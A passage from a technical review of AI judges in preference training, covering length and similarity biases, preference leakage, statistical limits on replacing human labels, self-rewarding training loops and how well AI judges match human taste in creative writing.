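Length bias is harder to correct because a longer response may really be better. Researchers can isolate the bias by padding a response with text that adds nothing. On this test, Yang and colleagues' measure of length bias fell from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Results depend heavily on the padding used. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the median 2026 judge kept 98% of its verdicts on an established length test but only 86% on a new one.

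In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges' preference for length with people's. They took 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with preferences from 102 researchers, and had four AI judges compare each pair in both orders. They then used a regression to separate the effect of length from those of citations and content. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' choices, but the Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred longer answers. Telling the judges in the prompt to avoid length bias left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

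Training a judge to compare responses can remove one surface bias and leave another. Skywork, the only one of the four AI judges trained specifically for this task, had almost no preference for length, but it penalised answers with many citations far more than the researchers did. When the difference in citation counts between two answers grew by one standard deviation, the answer with more citations became 12.8 percentage points less likely to win with Skywork and 3.5 points less likely with the researchers. The researchers could open the cited sources, while the AI judges saw only the citations.

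Statistical control for length, such as Lee and colleagues' regression, doesn't depend on the judge following instructions, but it assumes that length should have no effect on the judgment. Where people value some extra length, the developer should instead reduce the judge's preference for length to the human level, which takes human labels to measure.

### Preference for similar models

Language models tend to rate their own responses too highly. Using a different model as judge seems an obvious remedy, but Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity as

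$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% instead, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

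Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

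Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for larger judges. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, and the judges were all models from 2024. The questions also had right answers, so the preference could be stronger or weaker on matters of taste.

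### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this effect *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If the student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other student's teacher, its average is 50%. Its own teacher's figure is a fifth higher than that average, so the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the average scores on two benchmarks were as follows:

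| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data came from a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

One of the two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, already corrects for length, and the same-model score on it was still 18.4%.

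The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. This may mean that neither judge was biased, but the score would also be zero if both favoured the same student equally, because it compares the judges only with each other and not with human verdicts.

Leakage was much weaker when the teachers supplied only preference labels. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written answers, then trained it with DPO on each teacher's choices between pairs of responses. The average leakage score fell to 5.2%. RLAIF therefore seems less prone to leakage than imitation, although many developers use both. Leakage was also weaker on mathematics questions than on writing and other tasks with more than one good answer.

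The judges apparently weren't recognising their students, since they did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to pick out their own student's answers. But a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82% accuracy, so each teacher had left a detectable style. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing only the formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

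Li and colleagues tested ways to correct GPT-4's bias toward models trained on its outputs. Using human verdicts as the reference, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred such a model than wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 points without correction. It was 18.3 with a different prompt and 18.7 with paraphrasing, but fell to 7.3 when they adjusted the judge's scores using a separate calibration set.

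### Why panels help less than their size suggests

A panel of judges removes mistakes that its members make independently. If the errors of $n$ judges all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average verdict is only as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Yang and colleagues estimated this correlation by sampling the same judge several times. For the MiniMax models on LLMBar it was between 0.66 and 0.71, so five votes are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1.5. For the Qwen3 judges it was at least 0.94. A panel of five Qwen3-1.7B votes was right on 48.2% of pairs, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

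Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. This may be because more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern, even after allowing for chance agreement, in 130 models tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers. If the pattern holds for newer models, a panel of the best available judges may be less diverse than a panel of weaker ones.

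Similarity between the judge and the policy also matters. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that specialised in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's 79.2%. The gain was larger where the two models had initially made different mistakes. The labels were for questions with known answers, so the result may not hold for preferences.

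In Yang and colleagues' test of debate between AI judges, Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% accuracy, 24 points higher than in the first round. But GLM-5.1 reached 90.0% alone, so the debate may only have brought the panel's verdict into line with that of its better member. Some of the apparent gain may also come from errors in reading the verdicts, because the software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for the first response and kept no record of them.

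### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out how many human labels an AI judge can save when a developer estimates how often a model's responses are good. Each response is either good or bad, and the human label is correct by definition. The developer has $n$ randomly chosen responses with both human and AI labels, and as many others as needed with only AI labels.

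For any method whose estimates are right on average, the limit has the same form as Frankel and colleagues' floor for training updates. Combined with the judge's labels, $n$ human labels are worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels alone, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the human and AI labels. Dorner and colleagues add a limit on $\rho$ itself. If the judge's labels are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's responses are good, then $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Even unlimited AI labels can then at most double the effective number of human labels.

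Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are bad and that the judge mislabels 10% of responses. In the best case, the judge catches every bad response and all its mistakes are false alarms. Half of its warnings are then wrong, because there are as many false alarms as bad responses. This gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If the judge instead misses half the bad responses and raises half as many false alarms, it is still right 90% of the time, but each human label counts as only 1.25 labels. The evaluation then needs a fifth fewer human labels than it would without the judge.

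The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the standard correction method can make each human label count as at most $2/\varepsilon$ labels. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes, each label can count as at most four.

Dorner and colleagues tested their result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. With yes-or-no labels, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the gain a little. For one judge, Llama 3.1 405B, it then slightly exceeded two on a model 5 points less accurate than the judge.

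A new frontier model is the hardest case because the only available judges are comparable or older models. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where judging a response is much easier than producing it, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Their theorem also applies to crowdworkers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model.

Pairwise preferences need a separate calculation, because a model that wins half its comparisons has a score of only 50%, and most judges are right more often than that. If the better response is equally likely to be in either position and the judge errs equally often both ways, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The bound then gives:

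| Agreement between judge and people | Most that each human label can count for |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

At 85% agreement, the factor of two is much smaller than the factor of seven that Xia and colleagues' formula suggests. Their formula compares upper limits on how far a trained policy falls short, while the table gives the precision of an estimated win rate. On subjective tasks, people often agree on only about 70% of pairs, so an AI judge can save few human labels if the aim is to match individual choices.

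### Judges with known error rates

The limit comes from having to learn the judge's error rates from the human labels. Suppose a developer already knows that a judge accepts 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. If 80% of a model's responses are good, the judge accepts 76% of them. If only 50% are good, it accepts 55%. The judge shrinks the real difference of 30 points to 21, and the developer can undo this exactly:

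$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{accepted share} - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2}$$

More AI labels now make the estimate as precise as the developer likes.

In practice, the developer has to estimate both error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the number of human labels needed for this correction to beat the raw score rises steeply as the judge's accuracy falls toward chance. If the judge is right a fraction $q$ of the time on both good and bad responses, this number is proportional to $2q/(2q-1)^2$. A judge that is right 60% of the time needs about ten times as many labels as one that is right 90% of the time.

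Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to estimate the failure rate better from the same labels by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. They use the human labels to set a range for each error rate, then find the failure rate and error rates that best fit all the human and AI labels together, keeping the error rates within their ranges. This rules out implausible estimates that a small sample of human labels could otherwise produce by chance.

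The approach avoids Dorner and colleagues' limit because it accepts some bias in return for less random variation. If the error rates were known exactly, the variance would be

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(N/n)\rho^2}$$

where $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance with $n$ human labels alone and $N$ is the number of responses with only AI labels. With a $\rho^2$ of 0.2 and 100 times as many AI labels as human ones, each human label would count as 21. With error rates learned freely from the same data, it would count as only about 1.25.

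If a developer assumes the wrong error rates for an AI judge, the estimated share of bad responses will be biased, and more AI labels can't remove that bias. Suppose 5% of responses are bad, and the judge catches 90% of them but raises false alarms on 10% of good ones. It flags 14% of all responses. A developer who corrected for a false alarm rate of 8% instead of 10% would conclude that 7.3% of responses were bad.

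The actual gains were much smaller than the ideal formula suggests, because the ranges also came from the human labels. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method's average squared error was up to 9% lower than that of standard corrections, about the same improvement as 10% more human labels would give. When the researchers estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence, the reduction reached about 30%, mostly where human labels were scarce. In the main experiments the judges were much larger than the models they assessed, so the results don't show how well the method works on frontier models.

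### What a small human sample can correct

A few hundred human labels can correct an average error, such as a judge that is too lenient or overvalues length, provided the labels come from the responses the developer wants to assess. Correcting such a bias can help more than choosing more informative comparisons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested both with a Llama judge and a budget of 120 comparisons. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the share of the best candidates that the judge identified from 50% to only 51%, because the extra information made the estimate of a wrong ranking more precise. Modelling the judge's bias instead raised the share to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

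A correction for a judge's errors on one model may not work for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using the same error rates for two models greatly exaggerated the difference between them on engineering questions. With another judge, the uncorrected comparison was accurate only because the judge had underestimated both models by about the same amount. The error rates need to be measured on each model's own responses. The policy keeps changing during preference training, so an old sample gradually stops representing its responses.

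Rare errors are the hardest to correct. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that the judge overrates by half a point. A random sample of 500 responses would miss the phrase about 61% of the time. If β is 0.1, KL-penalised training multiplies the odds of such responses by $e^{5}$, or about 148, which raises their share from 0.1% to 13%. A new sample of 500 would then contain about 65 of them, enough to correct the error if the labellers can see what is wrong.

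## Repeated training on a model's own judgements

A developer can also have the policy judge its own responses, train it on those judgements, and repeat the process with each new version. Lee and colleagues had already found that a model can improve by training on its own ratings. If training also makes the model a better judge, the labels improve each round, and progress can continue beyond what a fixed judge would allow. In published experiments, such loops have improved models for one to four rounds, and some then made them worse.

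### How the loop works

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a model made by Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of how to score a response. A model wrote these scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. After this preparation, each round has five steps:

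1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each response out of 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average becomes the score.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If they tie, the researchers discard the prompt.
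5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy starts the next round.

The researchers measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before the loop, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The researchers also preferred the later versions in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts.

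Some of this gain may come from longer responses. The average response grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, and these win rates are not corrected for length. The gains were also smaller in mathematics and reasoning, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" cautions that it covers only three iterations in a single setting, and it expects the improvement to level off. One of the three was the initial fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own judgements only twice.

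### Results over more rounds

Three later studies ran the same kind of loop as a baseline for their own methods, mostly with smaller models: *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024), *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length except in the first row. The starting models and some details of the tests differ, so the win rates are comparable only within a row.

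| Study and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% | – |
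| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% | – |

The clearest decline is in Chen and colleagues' Llama model, whose length-corrected score fell from 21.80% in the second round to 16.86% in the third, below its starting point. Its uncorrected score was still higher in the third round than at the start (19.8% against 15.5%), so this remaining gain seems to have come from longer responses.

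Results also declined with Chen and colleagues' own method, which replaces the written score with the reward implicit in DPO, calculated from the current policy and the previous one. With this reward and a penalty for length, the Llama model reached 27.55% in the second round and fell to 20.61% in the third. A flaw in the scoring prompt therefore can't fully explain the decline.

The researchers suspect this happened because they used the same prompts in every round. They didn't test this, but the other studies drew new prompts for each round and saw no such fall on this benchmark. Reusing the responses as well as the prompts hurt Zephyr even more. Its win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0% in the second round of ordinary DPO on an existing dataset.

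### The judge improves more slowly than the writer

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the win rate doubled over two rounds of the loop, and the model's accuracy in predicting human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. That 3.0-point gain in accuracy was much smaller than the 13.6 points gained earlier by adding the scoring examples to the initial fine-tuning. The loop trains the model to write better responses and contains no new examples of scoring, so any improvement in judging is a side effect.

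Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their baseline's verdicts with GPT-4's on 170 fixed pairs of responses. Agreement was 57% after the first round and 53% after the fourth, not much better than guessing. The baseline did get better at choosing the best and worst of seven responses. GPT-4 agreed with its choices 55% of the time after the first round and 64% after the fourth.

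Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing only the judge in the loop with Auto-J, a separate model built for judging. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones, so the model's own judgement had been limiting the loop. A larger judge isn't always better, however. When Wu and colleagues used a 34-billion-parameter reward model, the resulting policy won 24.6% of comparisons after one round, compared with 27.9% for their own method. They suspect that the reward model favoured longer responses.

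Very small models may be unable to start the loop. *CREAM* (2024) suggests that scoring by written instructions may work only for larger models such as Llama 70B. Wang and colleagues' results put the threshold lower. The win rate of their 3-billion-parameter model barely rose, from 3.0% to 3.4%, but that of their 8-billion-parameter model more than doubled.

### Candidates that are too alike to rank

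As a policy improves, its worst responses improve too, and training tends to make its responses less varied. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the response pairs from each of the loop's four rounds. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the trained model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

Similar pairs weaken training in two ways. One follows from the update that DPO makes for each pair, which is proportional to

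$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ measures how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred response $y_w$ over the rejected one $y_l$ than the reference policy does. The last bracket is the change in the model's weights that would make $y_w$ more likely, minus the change that would make $y_l$ more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. When the responses are near-paraphrases, the two changes almost cancel, so the model learns very little from the pair.

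The labels also become less reliable as the responses get closer in quality. Suppose one response is a full point better than another, and the judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The judge then ranks the pair correctly 92% of the time. If the gap shrinks to a ninth of a point and the judge doesn't improve, it is right only 56% of the time. A judge that improves slowly may therefore not keep the labels as accurate as in the first round.

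The evidence that this stops the loop altogether is weaker. Wang and colleagues' baseline still gained 2.4 points on AlpacaEval in its fourth round, although its scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly. Ties also don't necessarily become more common. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, which produced 3,696 usable pairs in the first round, 3,588 in the second and 3,646 in the third. In each round, about a quarter of the prompts gave no pair because the scores were all equal. These counts don't show how large the score gaps were in the remaining pairs.

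Wang and colleagues' remedy takes the two sides of a pair from different versions of the model:

- **The rejected response** comes from the original model whenever that model's worst response scores lower than the current model's worst.
- **The preferred response** can come from a temporary "future" model, which the researchers train for one extra round on the current pairs.

Two rounds of this method take about as much computing as four ordinary ones. They brought the Llama 3.1 8B model's win rate to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary loop. Most of the improvement came from the old rejected responses, which raised the win rate to 25.7% without the future model, though over four rounds instead of two. A 70-billion-parameter model benefited less, reaching 38.7% compared with 35.6% for the ordinary loop.

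Old responses keep the gap wide, but they mostly teach the policy to avoid faults it may no longer have. They don't help it tell a good response from a slightly better one, and the same model still makes every judgement.

### The judge's errors as training targets

As the gap in quality between responses shrinks, the judge's systematic errors also determine the outcome of more comparisons, even if the errors stay the same size. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 points to the longer of two responses. A shorter response that is a full point better still wins, but one that is only 0.1 points better loses every time.

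The loop can then compound the error, because each round usually uses the previous round's model as its reference policy. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not over the whole run. Suppose 1% of responses contain a stock phrase that the judge overrates by 0.1 points, and β is 0.1. One round of ideal KL-penalised training multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e$, which raises its share to 2.7%. After four rounds the factor is $e^4$, or about 55, and the share is 36%. If every round had kept the original reference policy, the share would have stayed at 2.7%.

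*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that training a model on its own text, without any judge, steadily amplifies its initial biases if the model learns in an approximately Bayesian way. A good judge could filter out some of these biases, but a model that judges its own text is likely to have the same ones.

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, isolates how biased labels lead to biased output by using a judge separate from the model being trained. Qian tried to make a small Chinese model write short essays that sound less formulaic and more like speech. A larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each pair of essays in both orders, and Qian used the verdicts that agreed as DPO labels. The five "iterations" are different training recipes applied to the same starting model, so errors could not accumulate from one to the next.

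| Version | Training pairs | Change to the recipe | Median length in characters | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 237 | – |
| 1 | 89 | None | 151 | 83% |
| 2 | 240 | More pairs and steps | 75 | Not tested |
| 3 | 90 | Only pairs of similar length | 121 | Not tested |
| 4 | 240 | Strong anchor | 173 | Not tested |
| 5 | 240 | Weak anchor | 156 | 77% |

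The prompts asked for about 300 characters. The judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the consistent pairs, and training on more of these pairs shrank the model's essays to a quarter of the requested length. Matching the lengths within each pair didn't fully prevent the shrinking, which Qian attributes to colloquial writing tending to be brief. The "anchor" in the last two versions adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving the preferred essay a high probability, not just a higher one than the rejected essay. A strong anchor restored some of the length but removed much of the spoken style, while a weak one kept that style.

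The win rates are much less certain than the collapse in length. They come from 24 pairs of essays from only eight prompts, and the 95% interval for the last version runs from 60% to 92%. The judge that supplied the labels also picked the winners in the tests, and Qian has not confirmed that people share its preferences. For some versions, Qian's text also reports longer essays than the table does, including 213 characters for the last one.

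Models trained repeatedly on their own judgements tend to drift towards longer responses. Wu and colleagues counteract this by choosing the shortest response among those scored near the top and rejecting the longest among those scored near the bottom. This kept the average length close to 2,000 characters through all four rounds. The method works because length is a known bias that is easy to measure, so researchers couldn't write a similar rule for an error they hadn't noticed.

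### Training the judge as well

Wu and colleagues' meta-rewarding method trains the model to judge as well as to respond, which should help if judging lags because nothing trains it. The same model writes responses, judges them and, as a "meta-judge", compares its own judgements. For each prompt, the researchers take the response whose 11 scores vary most. The meta-judge reads the written judgements behind those scores in pairs and chooses the more accurate one in each pair. The best and worst judgements then become a DPO pair, which is used alongside the usual pairs of responses.

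The table compares this method with the self-rewarding baseline. Agreement is with GPT-4 on the 170 fixed pairs.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 53% | 55% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 56% | 59% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53% | 57% |

Meta-rewarding gave the better policy, but the evidence that it gave a better judge is weak. With 170 pairs, a difference of four points in agreement could easily be chance. When each model picked its own best and worst responses, GPT-4 agreed more often with the meta-rewarding model at first, but by the fourth round it agreed with both models 64% of the time. Agreement with human rankings rose early on, but the improvement did not last.

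The meta-judge soon developed biases of its own. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. It also increasingly preferred whichever judgement came first. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and report that the meta-judge's order bias hindered further progress in the third. Adding a meta-judge had recreated the original problem, since nothing outside the model could correct it.

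Chen and colleagues add outside information by mixing the original preference labels into each round. A 50% share of original labels worked best for Zephyr and a 10% share for Llama. These mixtures gave better results than the model's own labels alone in the first two rounds, but performance still fell in the third.

### What the 2026 theory proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. Their result depends on a choice of reward that differs from Yuan and colleagues'. The model never reads a response and scores it. The reward is simply the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to the response:

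$$r_t(x,y)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

The main theorem concerns the final model after $T$ rounds, each with $n$ pairs of responses. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it states that with high probability

$$\Pr_x\big(\pi_T(y^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

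The response $y^*$ is the most likely one under the final model. The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the model gives this response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model spreads its probability over many responses, $c$ is the lowest probability that any most likely response has during the run, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest lead of a most likely response over the runner-up. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the ideal update.

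Human preference and correctness appear nowhere in the formula. The theorem shows that the model becomes more certain of its favourite response, whether or not that response is good. The exact solution of KL-penalised training, which multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, makes the reason plain. With this reward, it becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto \pi_t\cdot e^{\log \pi_t/\beta}=\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

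If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time will give the wrong answer 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This is progress by the theorem's measure, even though the model is wrong more often. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as making the model internally consistent, and acknowledge that these rounds do not aim to fit an outside preference.

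Making a model more consistent can still improve its performance. Suppose the model's most likely answer is correct on 70% of questions, but its sampled answers are correct only 55% of the time because it often gives a less likely one. Increasing the probability of the most likely answer raises accuracy towards 70%, but no further. This would produce early gains followed by a plateau, the pattern Fu and colleagues say their theory explains.

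The theorem supports repeated training less strongly than the paper suggests. The paper emphasises that the second term in the large bracket, which contains the influence of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But $c$ is a minimum over all prompts and all rounds, including the starting model, so $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ cannot exceed $1/\sqrt c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and the rounds after the first can at most halve the bound in total. If the starting model is very uncertain on even one prompt, $c$ is small and the first term stays large however many rounds are run.

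The guarantee doesn't extend to loops like Yuan and colleagues', in which the model writes out scores for its answers. A model that usually writes a wrong answer may still score the right one higher when it sees both, and training on that score can correct the mistake. It may also score a fluent wrong answer above a correct one it would normally write. Which happens more often depends on how well the model judges, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

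## How well AI labels match people on subjective tasks

A model's judgment is hardest to evaluate on subjective tasks, where the only standard is what people prefer. On creative writing, AI judges agree with people on about 50% to 75% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Much of this range comes from how researchers chose the pairs and whose preferences they counted, so a single low or high figure is weak evidence about AI judges in general.

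### A benchmark without obvious mistakes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise good writing when neither response contains an obvious mistake. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025 and has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in genres such as fiction, poetry, advertising and role-play.

Twenty language models wrote the responses, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 means formulaic, 2 means competent but predictable, and 3 means good enough to publish. The benchmark included a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least one point.

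The table shows how often each type of judge chose the response that the annotators preferred. Each model has one English and one Chinese score.

| Type of judge | Models | Average | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Language model prompted to choose | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
| Reward model that first reasons in writing | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

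Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste requires written reasoning, and they quote 81.8% for reasoning reward models as a class, but that figure is one model's English score. Another model of the same size and series scored 56.8% in English. Prompted models that reason at length had no clear advantage either, and OpenAI's o3 matched the annotators on 48.1% of English pairs. The paper's discussion gives the best bilingual reward model's score as 62.5%, which contradicts the paper's own table.

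The table of results also lists identical English scores in seven of the eight genres for two reward models from different developers, a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics and a 27-billion-parameter general model. Their scores in the eighth genre differ by one point. This is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the average for score-only reward models to only 53.5%, but the claim that larger reward models do no better depends heavily on the 27-billion-parameter model.

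Ying and colleagues also describe "catastrophic" failures in single genres, such as a score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre seems to contain only 11 pairs, and 18.2% is 2 out of 11. If 21 models all guessed, the chance that at least one would score this low is about even.

The averages over all genres are more reliable, and they show that not every judge was guessing. With 1,200 pairs, a guessing model would almost always score between 47% and 53%. The best score-only reward model reached 62.6% in English. In Chinese, o3 scored 42.0% on 600 pairs, about four standard errors below 50%. Unless many of its verdicts were unreadable, it must have tended to choose what the annotators rejected. The annotators had instructions to mark down rigid templates, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph, so a judge that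 favours tidy structure would often disagree with them.

The pairs are also less well matched for length than the abstract suggests. In English, the preferred responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. Always picking the longer response would probably beat random guessing, so even a high score doesn't prove literary taste.

### Why judges did better on Reddit stories

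*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from AI judges. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to a prompt and vote for the stories they like. In each pair, the preferred story is the one with more upvotes.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers tried to remove other influences. Both stories in a pair needed at least 10 upvotes, and the difference had to be at least 25% of the winner's total. The winner also had to be posted later, so that it couldn't have won merely by being visible for longer. The longer story won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

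Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the votes on 73% of pairs, and several other leading models of the time matched them on about 70%. Small open models matched 58% to 66%. Reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%. Adding written reasoning lowered their agreement with the votes to 72%, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues concluded.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on the Reddit stories but 49% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. Because the same models judged both sets, the gaps must come from the pairs, the labels or the instructions.

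Several differences probably contributed:

- Amateur writers wrote the Reddit stories, and their work varies more than that of language models answering the same prompt.
- Upvotes combine the views of many readers, while each label in WritingPreferenceBench depends on three annotators with the same training.
- Fein and colleagues chose the best of several instructions for each family of judges, and some of these asked the judge to predict upvotes instead of judging quality.
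- The stories date from 2023 or later, so the training data of judges released in 2025 may include some of them.

A follow-up experiment by Fein and colleagues suggests that who wrote the stories matters. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people then compared the stories that the team's best reward model had scored highest and lowest. People chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. They should have been the easiest to rank, because the reward model had scored the two stories furthest apart.

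Preference training usually compares a single model's responses to the same prompt, so the results on AI-written stories are a better guide to the quality of AI labels in training than the 73% on Reddit fiction.

### A retest with newer judges

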